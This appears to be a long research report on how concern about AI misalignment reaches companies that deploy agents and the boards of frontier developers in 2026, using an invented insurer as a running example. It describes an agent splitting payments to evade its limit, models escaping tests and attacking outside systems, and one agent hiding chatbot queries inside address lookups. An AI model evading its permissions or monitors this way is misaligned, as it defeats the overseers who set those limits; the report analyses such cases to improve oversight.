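A vendor might answer the first question by writing that its agent has "industry-leading safeguards" and has never exceeded its authority. This is nearly useless, because it doesn't say whether anyone looked. A better answer, also invented, would be:

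> We simulated 500 claims above the limit, with a deadline and no approver available. The agent waited in 489 cases. In the other 11, it looked for a way around the limit, and it found one in two of those cases. We have attached the records of all 11. Your payment system should enforce the limit, because the model won't always stay within it.

The second answer makes the vendor look worse, so the insurer should score the two carefully. If its procurement staff give the most points to the vendor with the fewest reported incidents, vendors will learn to stop looking for incidents.

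Even if the agent had waited in all 500 test cases, its true rate of evasion could still be as high as about 0.6%. If 2,000 claims a quarter exceeded the limit, that rate would mean about 12 evasions, and more if real conditions prompted evasion more often than the test did.

The vendor may not know the answers, since it didn't train the model. A reply of "we don't know, and the developer wouldn't tell us" is still useful, because the insurer can respond by keeping payments under human control. A small insurer is unlikely to get a frontier developer to run tests for it, but it can more easily ask to see the tests the vendor has already run.

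### The contract

Answers to a questionnaire are worth more if the contract makes them binding. The insurer's lawyers would normally negotiate the fee, data protection, liability and the right to leave. For an AI agent, they could add something like this:

> The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, and the insurer may keep the existing version during that time. If the vendor learns that the agent has acted outside its permissions, at the insurer or at another customer, it tells the insurer within two working days and provides the records. If the developer or a government withdraws the model, the vendor tells the insurer the same day and doesn't switch to another model without the insurer's consent.

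The first sentence would have let the insurer test the new model before the 20 April change, after which the split payments began. The second would let the insurer learn from other companies' incidents, which it has no other reliable way to hear about. The vendor may resist because its other customers want confidentiality, but the vendor could describe an incident without naming the customer.

The third sentence covers the suspension of a model by a government, which few contracts addressed before June 2026. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that most company agreements didn't anticipate this, and tells companies to check clauses that promise a model will be available and force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Under many force majeure clauses, the vendor would owe the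 insurer nothing for the interruption.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't comply for foreigners alone, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July and that the department had still given no explanation.

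Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It replied that the method revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers discovered the bypass and took it to the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* lists Amazon's cloud service among those that sold Fable 5. If the reports are right, a company that sells the model tested it for a dangerous ability, and the result changed what every customer could use. The government made that decision, not the companies buying the model.

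The immediate harm to customers was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The harm could be greater with a model that had been in use for a year. The invented insurer's agent settles about 1,400 claims a week. If it stopped, the insurer would need about 11 handlers, each settling 25 claims a day, and it might have let them go after the agent's successful first quarter.

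Gartner recommended deciding in advance which tasks can move to another model and which should go back to people. It warned against accepting the vendor's automatic replacement, since another model may differ in its safety behaviour and use of tools. This is good advice for the insurer, because a backup model that passes every accuracy test might still split payments. Gartner also told chief information officers, in *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy*, that relying on one model was a "fatal liability". That seems exaggerated for a three-day-old product, but Gartner is right that boards should pay for a backup before they need one.

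In January, 81% of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models, so many already had an alternative. But an agent can still be hard to move, because its instructions, tools and tests may all depend on one model.

Customers don't seem to have left Anthropic in large numbers after the order. In Ramp's data, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, while OpenAI's share was 39.7%. A Financial Times story, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that the order hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June but that growth then recovered. The share of AI-using businesses that paid for platforms offering open-source models rose by just 0.2 points to 6.1%. Anthropic's share might have risen faster without the order, and the US data doesn't cover foreign customers, who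 had the most reason to leave.

Foreign customers and suppliers of alternatives sounded more worried. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European AI research organisation, told Willing that the events showed a dangerous dependence on US systems. The head of Applied Compute, which helps companies build their own models, reported more interest in the past month than in the whole previous year, according to the Chinese trade-press article *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026). He would profit from that interest, and it may not lead to purchases.

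Companies may also have to know more about their own users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists as a business risk that similar orders could come again, along with a February order that told federal agencies to stop using its models.

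Most of this advice treats the withdrawal as a supply interruption. A company that follows it will buy from two vendors and may never ask why the government was worried about the first one. Having a second vendor protects the company if it loses access to one model, but does not reduce the harm someone could do by misusing either.

### Insurance

The insurer also needs to know what its own insurance would cover if the agent caused serious harm. General liability policies cover some injuries and damage to other people. Directors' and officers' (D&O) policies cover claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it. Neither would normally cover money the agent sent to customers by mistake.

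Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a far broader exclusion, for policies including D&O, that applies to almost any use of AI. If the invented insurer's directors had a policy with that wording, they could lose cover for most lawsuits about the claims agent. The company should read its policies before it signs with the vendor, rather than waiting until renewal.

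The D&O Diary (2026) and Allianz, which sells directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, surveyed 250 insurers, brokers and insured companies. About 56% thought D&O policies needed amending for AI, and 44% didn't. But most who commented thought existing policies were generally adequate, and one wrote that customers wanted confirmation of cover rather than new exclusions.

The directors who rely on these policies seem fairly relaxed about their cover. The broker WTW and the law firm Reed Smith surveyed 975 senior decision-makers, and WTW's insurance business published the results (Willis, 2026). Among respondents, 56% considered AI a very or extremely important risk, as did 71% of those in North America. Their main concerns were AI errors and misinformation (50%), fraud (40%) and failing to adopt AI (38%). Only 55% thought their board had the skills to oversee AI, but 77% were confident in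 the scope of their D&O cover and 73% in its financial limits.

According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber and Health and Safety Lead D&O Concerns* (2026), Martin Stewart, an underwriter at the insurer HDI Global who is quoted in the same WTW report, said only 30% of clients were confident in both their cover and their limits. This can't be the same measure, because if 77% of a group are confident in one and 73% in the other, at least 50% must be confident in both. Stewart may have counted only the most confident answers or been describing other clients. He was also recommending that companies discuss buying more cover.

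Insurers could still make companies more careful. In the D&O Diary survey, 91% of insurers and 59% of brokers agreed that a company's lack of transparency about its use of AI should count against it when insurers assess its risk. A company that had to explain its AI agents every year to get cover would have to know what they do. But the concerns ranked in the survey were spending on AI, exaggerated claims about it, privacy, regulators, discrimination and intellectual property. Neither misalignment nor catastrophic harm was on the list. Insurers have their own reason to ask about misalignment, since one faulty model could produce claims at hundreds of their customers in the same week.

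### Which purchases reach the board

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI purchases go to a board for approval. Companies usually send a purchase to the board if it costs more than a set amount, and AI often costs less. Wang and colleagues studied companies that mostly have revenue above $1 billion, and put their average spending on language models at about $7 million a year. That is less than 1% of revenue, and most of these companies split it among several developers.

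An agent's price is a poor measure of its power. Suppose the invented insurer pays its vendor $900,000 a year for an agent, and its board votes only on purchases above $5 million. The chief executive could sign the contract alone, and the directors might never vote on the agent. But if the agent settles 18,000 claims a quarter at an average of $700, it will pay out about $50 million a year.

In the D&O Diary survey, 94% of respondents thought boards should approve a company's internal AI policies. Such a policy could also specify which purchases go to the board. After the June withdrawal, Gartner suggested that companies decide which AI systems to repair first by ranking them on how critical they are to the business, how much they do on their own, whether people can reverse their actions and how much they depend on one model. The same ranking would work just as well for approvals. The claims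 agent would rank high on at least three of the four measures, so the directors would have to approve it and its $2,000 limit before it started paying claims.

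## When warnings change a deployment

After a company signs a contract for an AI agent, it still has to decide what the agent may do. Staff can change these permissions in an afternoon, whereas replacing a vendor can take months. If a concern about misalignment ever changes a decision at a company that doesn't train frontier models, it may well be a decision about permissions. Several US banks tightened their agents' permissions in 2026, after experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and got into other organisations' systems.

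### What a deployer can decide

The invented insurer's claims agent needs to read the claim and the policy, write to the customer and send money. It doesn't need staff email or a password to other systems. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI, who favours narrowing each agent's job over giving one agent full access. The insurer could have one agent assess claims and another prepare payments, so that neither could settle a claim alone, although two agents built on the same model may share its faults. The article also cites a survey of 500 companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research, in which only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

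Requiring human approval is an expensive way to limit an agent. Suppose half of the 18,000 claims the agent settles each quarter are for more than $500. Lowering its settlement limit from $2,000 to $500 would send about 690 more claims a week to people. The insurer would need six more handlers if each worked through 25 claims a day from scratch. It would need only two if each checked 100 of the agent's proposals a day, but they would have less than five minutes for each claim. A handler who has seen the agent get 300 claims right in a row may also stop reading new ones.

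Logs help only if reviewers look for the right thing. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) reports that Intuit, a financial software company, records every AI request and response in its system. Even with such a log, a reviewer who checked the insurer's payments one at a time would miss the splits, because a payment of $1,800 is within a $2,000 limit. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, says auditors must test an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as each step, "including the unexpected paths".

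Somebody on duty has to be able to switch the agent off without asking the head of claims, who may be asleep or reluctant. That person will hesitate if there is no other way to process the agent's 1,400 claims a week, so the insurer also needs a plan for handling them. Tickoo thinks an off switch should be the last line of defence. It only helps once someone notices a problem, but a cap on the agent's total daily payments limits losses even before then. The agent normally pays out about $140,000 a day, so a cap of $250,000 would rarely interrupt it. If the agent went wrong and nobody noticed for three days, the insurer could lose at most $750,000.

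The insurer also has to decide when to widen a pilot, and good results in a trial are weak evidence that an agent is ready for more. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people in August 2026. Among those whose companies test AI before launch, 61% had seen an agent or feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers, according to Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*. The insurer might write its rule like this:

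> The agent starts with 500 claims a month and a limit of $500. We raise the limit to $2,000 after three months if the agent has made no unauthorised payments and staff have explained every blocked attempt. A new model, tool or instruction restarts the three months.

At the later rate of three split claims in 18,000, there is a 78% chance that the pilot's 1,500 claims would include none. The last sentence of the rule may also be too strict, because developers change their models so often that the agent might never finish its three months. Dimitriadis would reassess controls whenever a company changes the model, the tools or the prompt, or gives the agent a broader mandate, but he wouldn't treat every update equally. A new model needs another three months, since the splits began after a model change, but a corrected spelling mistake in the agent's letters doesn't.

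### What EU law will require

EU law will turn some of these choices into duties. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring staff, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people who have the training and authority for it
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, where it controls them
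- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents
- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace, and tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them.

Public bodies, lenders that score credit and companies that price life or health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start.

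Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Even if the invented insurer operated in the EU, the duties probably wouldn't cover its claims agent, because paying home and car claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If they did, the three split payments might not oblige the insurer to stop using the agent, since the customers got the money they were owed. The Act is meant to protect people from AI systems, and an agent can evade its owner's limits without hurting anyone. But a company can voluntarily adopt the same duties for an agent the law doesn't cover.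 The requirement to give overseers real authority would help the insurer most, because it would settle in advance who can switch the agent off.

### Seven restrictions from 2026

Companies rarely announce that they have cut an AI system's permissions, so most public cases come from journalists' sources. The earliest cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a user's computer. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) lists bans at the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun over security flaws and exposed data. Another entry in the same database, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), reports that Meta banned the agent over fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour.

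Both entries are AI-generated summaries, and the one on Meta may overstate what happened. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report in which a Meta executive told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad gave the 20 employees of his start-up a similar order because the tool was "unvetted and high-risk".

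Since May 2026, Meta has limited how engineers in its AI department use two competitors' coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026). Meta feared that the tools' output would end up in the training data for its own models, which could breach the suppliers' terms. In October, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported that both Meta and Microsoft wanted to rely less on other companies' AI.

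Cisco, which makes networking equipment, won't authorise any agent sold by an outside vendor. Thimaya Subaiya, its head of operations, told Kell that he wanted to avoid "agent sprawl". But Cisco was also greatly expanding its use of agents. In August, a month after the OpenAI models' escape, it launched its own agent platform, which about 90,000 employees can use. A central team has approved around 700 agents that employees built. Cisco went ahead after a very public warning, but with tighter central control. The platform is also good advertising for Cisco, because it runs on the kind of networking and security products that Cisco sells.

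Some customers give AI agents their bank login details, and banks have restricted these agents. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that some of them phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Banks often can't tell whether a customer asked for an action. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict these agents, and Morgan Stanley has begun to block them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, so its block may be a precaution. Most banks are moving towards letting agents see account information but not act on it.

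The banks then tightened controls on their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes several large and mid-sized banks that have separated their agents from critical systems, given them fewer credentials and isolated test environments from daily operations. Some limit how long an agent can run, prevent it from accessing passwords and plan for shutting it down. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026) also mentions kill switches. The sources attributed the changes to the escape of the OpenAI models, which had got into systems at OpenAI itself, at the AI company Hugging Face and at other organisations.

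| Type of reason | Date (2026) | Decision | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | February | Naver, Kakao and Danggeun ban OpenClaw | Security flaws and exposed data | OECD |
| Data leakage, partly misalignment | Early in the year | A Meta executive bars OpenClaw from a team's work laptops | Privacy and unpredictable behaviour | Slashdot, OECD |
| Law | May | Meta limits Claude Code and Codex in its AI department | Possible breach of suppliers' terms | CBINEWS |
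| Control of suppliers | By September | Cisco refuses agents from outside vendors | Too many separate agents | Kell |
| Control of suppliers | October | Meta and Microsoft seek to move staff off Claude | Reliance on other companies' AI | Hale |
| Cyberattack, partly misalignment | October | Morgan Stanley blocks customers' agents and other banks restrict them | Banks can't tell who authorised an action | Madison Mills |
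| Misalignment | November | Several US banks restrict their own agents | The escape of OpenAI's models | Reuters |

The November case is the best evidence so far that a concern about misalignment has changed deployments outside the AI industry. The sources, all anonymous, describe what the banks did and why, but are less clear about what the banks did before. Reuters reports that banks had already been cracking down on their internal agents, so they might have imposed some of these limits anyway. A few details come from only one person, and none of the sources mention whether any board discussed the change.

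None of the seven decisions was mainly about cost, errors or catastrophic harm. Fable 5's price may have kept companies from adopting it, but that doesn't count as a withdrawal. The June government order doesn't count either, because customers had no choice.

Some errors surely go unreported because companies deal with them quietly. In a Harris Poll survey for the software company Dataiku, 31% of 685 chief information officers in eight countries had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) puts the UK figure at 53% and infers that British companies have a governance problem. If each country had the same number of respondents, the other seven averaged 28%, and the difference between that and the UK figure is too large to be chance. But British companies may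 simply use more agents or watch them more closely.

In a survey by the analyst firm EMA, an even higher figure of 65% of companies had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This is a looser standard, because an agent can exceed its scope without affecting anyone. Neither figure distinguishes agents that made a mistake from agents that found a way around a rule. If even a tenth of these companies cut an agent's permissions afterwards, there have been far more restrictions than the seven in the table, and most were probably responses to ordinary faults.

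### Does severe risk arrive as cybersecurity?

Most large companies have a security team with a budget and access to senior management, so executives might hear about severe AI risk mainly as a cybersecurity problem. If so, we expect security staff to raise it, describe it in their own terms and respond with security measures.

The banks' response fits this well, since separating systems, restricting credentials and managing access are standard security work. The OpenAI incident was both a failure of control at OpenAI and a break-in at Hugging Face. A bank's security chief can take the break-in seriously without having a view on why the model did it.

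Writers for bankers and security staff have made the same translation. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) compares agents to employees who misuse legitimate access. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) treats groups of agents as a threat that banks need to defend against. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns banks about agents that take unexpected actions to achieve their assigned goals. That description fits the insurer's split payments exactly and is a good definition of one kind of misalignment, but Galletti presents the behavior as a source of vulnerabilities in a bank's systems.

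Public bodies have used the same route. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and five allied agencies published guidance on adopting agents. According to *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Jordan Mills, 2026), the guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Security teams can list misalignment under behaviour, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's list of threats had no clear place for it. NACD's June survey also recorded worry about Claude Mythos, a model known for finding security flaws.

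The wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is a weaker example. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop (November 2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring, and many are thought to involve AI. But the British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. A board that hears this will sensibly pay for faster repairs and better monitoring, but it has no reason to ask whether the company's own claims agent stays within its limits.

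The Record reported in November 2026 that hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post, also in November, that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element of the attack.

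The Binance tool gives a board good reason to ask what the company's own AI systems can access. People took over the tool, so the incident doesn't show misalignment, whereas the insurer's agent got around its limit without an attacker. The loss from the takeover was enormous for one company but far below the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe.

The hypothesis is about half right. Cybersecurity seems to be the main way that concern about misalignment has reached deployers, and at the banks it led to real limits. Concern about catastrophic risk doesn't seem to reach them this way, because companies hear about attacks on themselves and respond by protecting themselves. Part of the concern about misalignment also gets lost, because security teams are good at asking what an agent can reach but are less likely to ask the vendor why it tried to reach it.

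### The warnings of September to November

Public warnings about AI became much more dramatic in autumn 2026. In a post on 9 September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 164 million views, according to Business Standard. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI. By then Anthropic had joined OpenAI in pausing some training (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

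On 9 October, Anthropic published its report on its models' unintended actions on real websites. The next day, the AI critic Gary Marcus called on companies to take such agents off the market, "just like a car with defective brakes". *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) argued that nobody could trust the current generation.

No customer seems to have publicly cited any of these warnings as a reason for changing a deployment. The banks' new limits became public in late November, but Reuters' sources traced them to the OpenAI escape in July. One of the sources said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. The banks restricted customers' agents because of what some banks had seen in their own accounts. Meta's and Microsoft's plans to use Claude less became public three days before Anthropic's report.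 An escape with identifiable victims appears to have influenced companies more than several weeks of predictions and resignations.

VentureBeat's surveys give this idea some support. Among respondents whose companies use autonomous agents, the share who expected to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The share who allowed some changes without human review, or were working towards it, fell from 75% to 56%. Both changes came before Coxon and Amodei spoke out, and around the time news of the OpenAI escape was spreading.

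Plumb points out that the cause is unknown, and that each survey used a separate, self-selected group. The August group contained more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44%), but that doesn't explain the drop. Those people were more willing than the others to let agents work without review, so having more of them should have raised the figure.

In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing spending on reliability, while 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, down from 16% in July. The drop could be chance, but respondents weren't rushing to test their agents for misalignment. Companies that became more cautious seem to have relied on having a person approve what their agents do.

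Anthropic's October report arguably deserved more attention from customers than it got. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic conceded its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and using a computer, which are the skills companies buy agents for. The invented insurer's agent uses a computer all day, so the insurer's managers could reasonably have asked the vendor on 10 October whether its product had the same weakness.

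They would also have had reasons to wait. The incidents came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, and the company considered them much less serious than earlier ones in which its models broke into outside systems. Alex Balazs, Intuit's technology chief, told Kell in September that he took some comfort in most known cases having happened in testing. He still thought a company expected too much if it relied on the model itself to do the right thing. Jim Fowler, the technology chief of a telecommunications company, thought most businesses should choose "secure acceleration" over slowing down, since criminals and other countries wouldn't slow down.

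Early December was less than two months after Anthropic's report, which is little time for a large company to respond. Some companies may have tightened permissions without telling anyone. A vendor with many customers could settle whether they did by publishing how many of them let its agents act without approval each week, from before the OpenAI escape to the end of the year. VentureBeat could also repeat its survey and ask anyone whose answers changed why they did.

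### Do ordinary limits help whatever the motive?

Perhaps a company's reason for limiting an agent doesn't matter. If it keeps agents out of its payment system because of hackers, a misaligned agent can't misuse that system either. Business Standard reports that companies worry less about an agent with its own agenda than about an unpredictable system making unintended decisions. It quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks it is a bad idea to let software carry out plans written by a language model because the output is unpredictable, even without malice. A company that agreed with Newport would still limit its agents even if it rejected every theory of misalignment.

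This is mostly right for the harm that one agent can do at one company. The insurer's daily cap of $250,000 limits the loss equally whether the agent misread a flood exclusion, followed a hacker's orders or found a loophole. Limits could also reduce some very large risks. If thousands of companies use the same model and an update makes it misbehave everywhere in the same week, the total damage depends on how much each company has let it do.

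The argument is weaker when the agent is working against the limit. Suppose there are ten ways to exceed the insurer's payment limit and its staff have blocked nine. A mistake that hits one of the ten at random gets through one time in ten, but an agent that keeps trying until something works will always get through. It may leave up to nine blocked attempts in the log first, which gives the insurer a chance to stop it, but only if somebody checks the log for signs that an agent is trying to get around the limit. Schuett argues that traditional security controls aren't enough because agents can hold legitimate credentials and still improvise.

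Some restrictions also don't protect against misalignment, though they appear to. If Meta and Microsoft replace Claude with their own models, their employees will still be using agents, which may be better or worse at staying within limits. Cisco's ban on outside vendors helps by giving it one place to monitor everything, but it doesn't improve how the models on its platform behave. The insurer's settings for its own agent don't affect what a criminal can do with the same developer's model.

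The motive for a limit matters most when someone wants to remove it. A company that banned OpenClaw because it leaked data may allow it once the leak is fixed, even if the agent is still as unpredictable. Banks already expect to give customers' agents more access, because customers will want to use them. If the insurer's finance department backed the $500 limit only to save cash, the department will see no reason to keep it once cash improves. The insurer could prevent this by recording the security reason in the risk register too, with a note that the limit stays at $500 until the vendor can explain the splits.

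## What the boards of frontier AI developers hear and decide

Frontier developers decide which models to train and who may use them, so their directors face catastrophic risks that come from the company's own products. Anthropic's board, for example, has to consider whether the next model could help someone start a pandemic, while a bank's board might discuss a pandemic as something that would keep staff at home.

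These boards also get their evidence from the company's own employees rather than from a vendor. Those employees run the tests, read the logs and write the system card, often before anyone outside knows that the model exists. They can therefore raise a warning before release, when it is most useful, but if executives don't pass it on, the directors may have no other way to hear it. Employees usually own shares or options, which makes a warning that would delay a launch more credible.

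### Who can delay a release at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before a listing, describes two groups that choose the company's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects the majority. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors can't outvote the founders on these matters, however many shares they buy.

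The trust can't stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic's staff test each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the risk assessment and the plan for the model are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will always be tempted to use that argument. But if the two executives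 judge the safeguards good enough without relying on it, the policy requires no vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule that release decisions go to the board.

Directors who disagreed with the chief executive could still order a delay or replace the chief executive, and the trust could replace directors who refused to act. Each of these steps takes longer than the one before, while a company can release a model in an afternoon.

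The trust has also not always had a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, breaking ties. Amodei could therefore have won a vote in which all three of the trust's directors opposed him.

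The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. The trust elected both. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend heavily on how well Anthropic's staff explain the evidence.

Outside shareholders can do little if the company ignores the trust's terms. Sharma reports that they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion. The threshold is somewhat lower because some shares don't count, but only a handful of investors could reach it.

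The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In June, before these terms were public, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors. Changing the structure now requires agreement from several groups, according to Stokel-Walker, which should at least make it hard to do quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

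It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's board ordered the company's training pause and its limits on access to the Mythos models, approved them, or heard about them afterwards.

Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before every launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, a rise of about $5.2 billion. If a delay wiped out one such rise, it would cost 4% of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand, which the company could afford. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and customers who leave during a delay may not come back, so the real cost could be several times higher.

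### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's directors have a more direct power. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. An agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee therefore has to learn that something is wrong and overrule that decision.

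Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote. Christiano can recognise a weak safety argument, a skill that is rare on boards.

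OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, complained in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors who can't easily dismiss the chief executive need a smaller power that they can use, and halting a single release is a good candidate.

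There is no public case of the committee using it, but OpenAI has slowed down several times. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the company paused training for two weeks after the July escape, in which thousands of agents broke out and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced better isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent got out. It wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could use a service that looks up website addresses, and it hid questions to a public chatbot in its lookups. OpenAI paused training again until it had closed the gap and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

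The company also said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both decisions are costly, and they followed incidents in which OpenAI's models acted against its wishes, so they are strong evidence that misalignment can change a developer's decisions. They are much weaker evidence about the board, because the public accounts attribute the decisions to the company as a whole.

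The committee faced a harder test with the Astra models that OpenAI did release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its framework. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in December that its own tests supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can now buy GPT-6.2 Astra. The committee may have examined the safeguards closely and found them adequate, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

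### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

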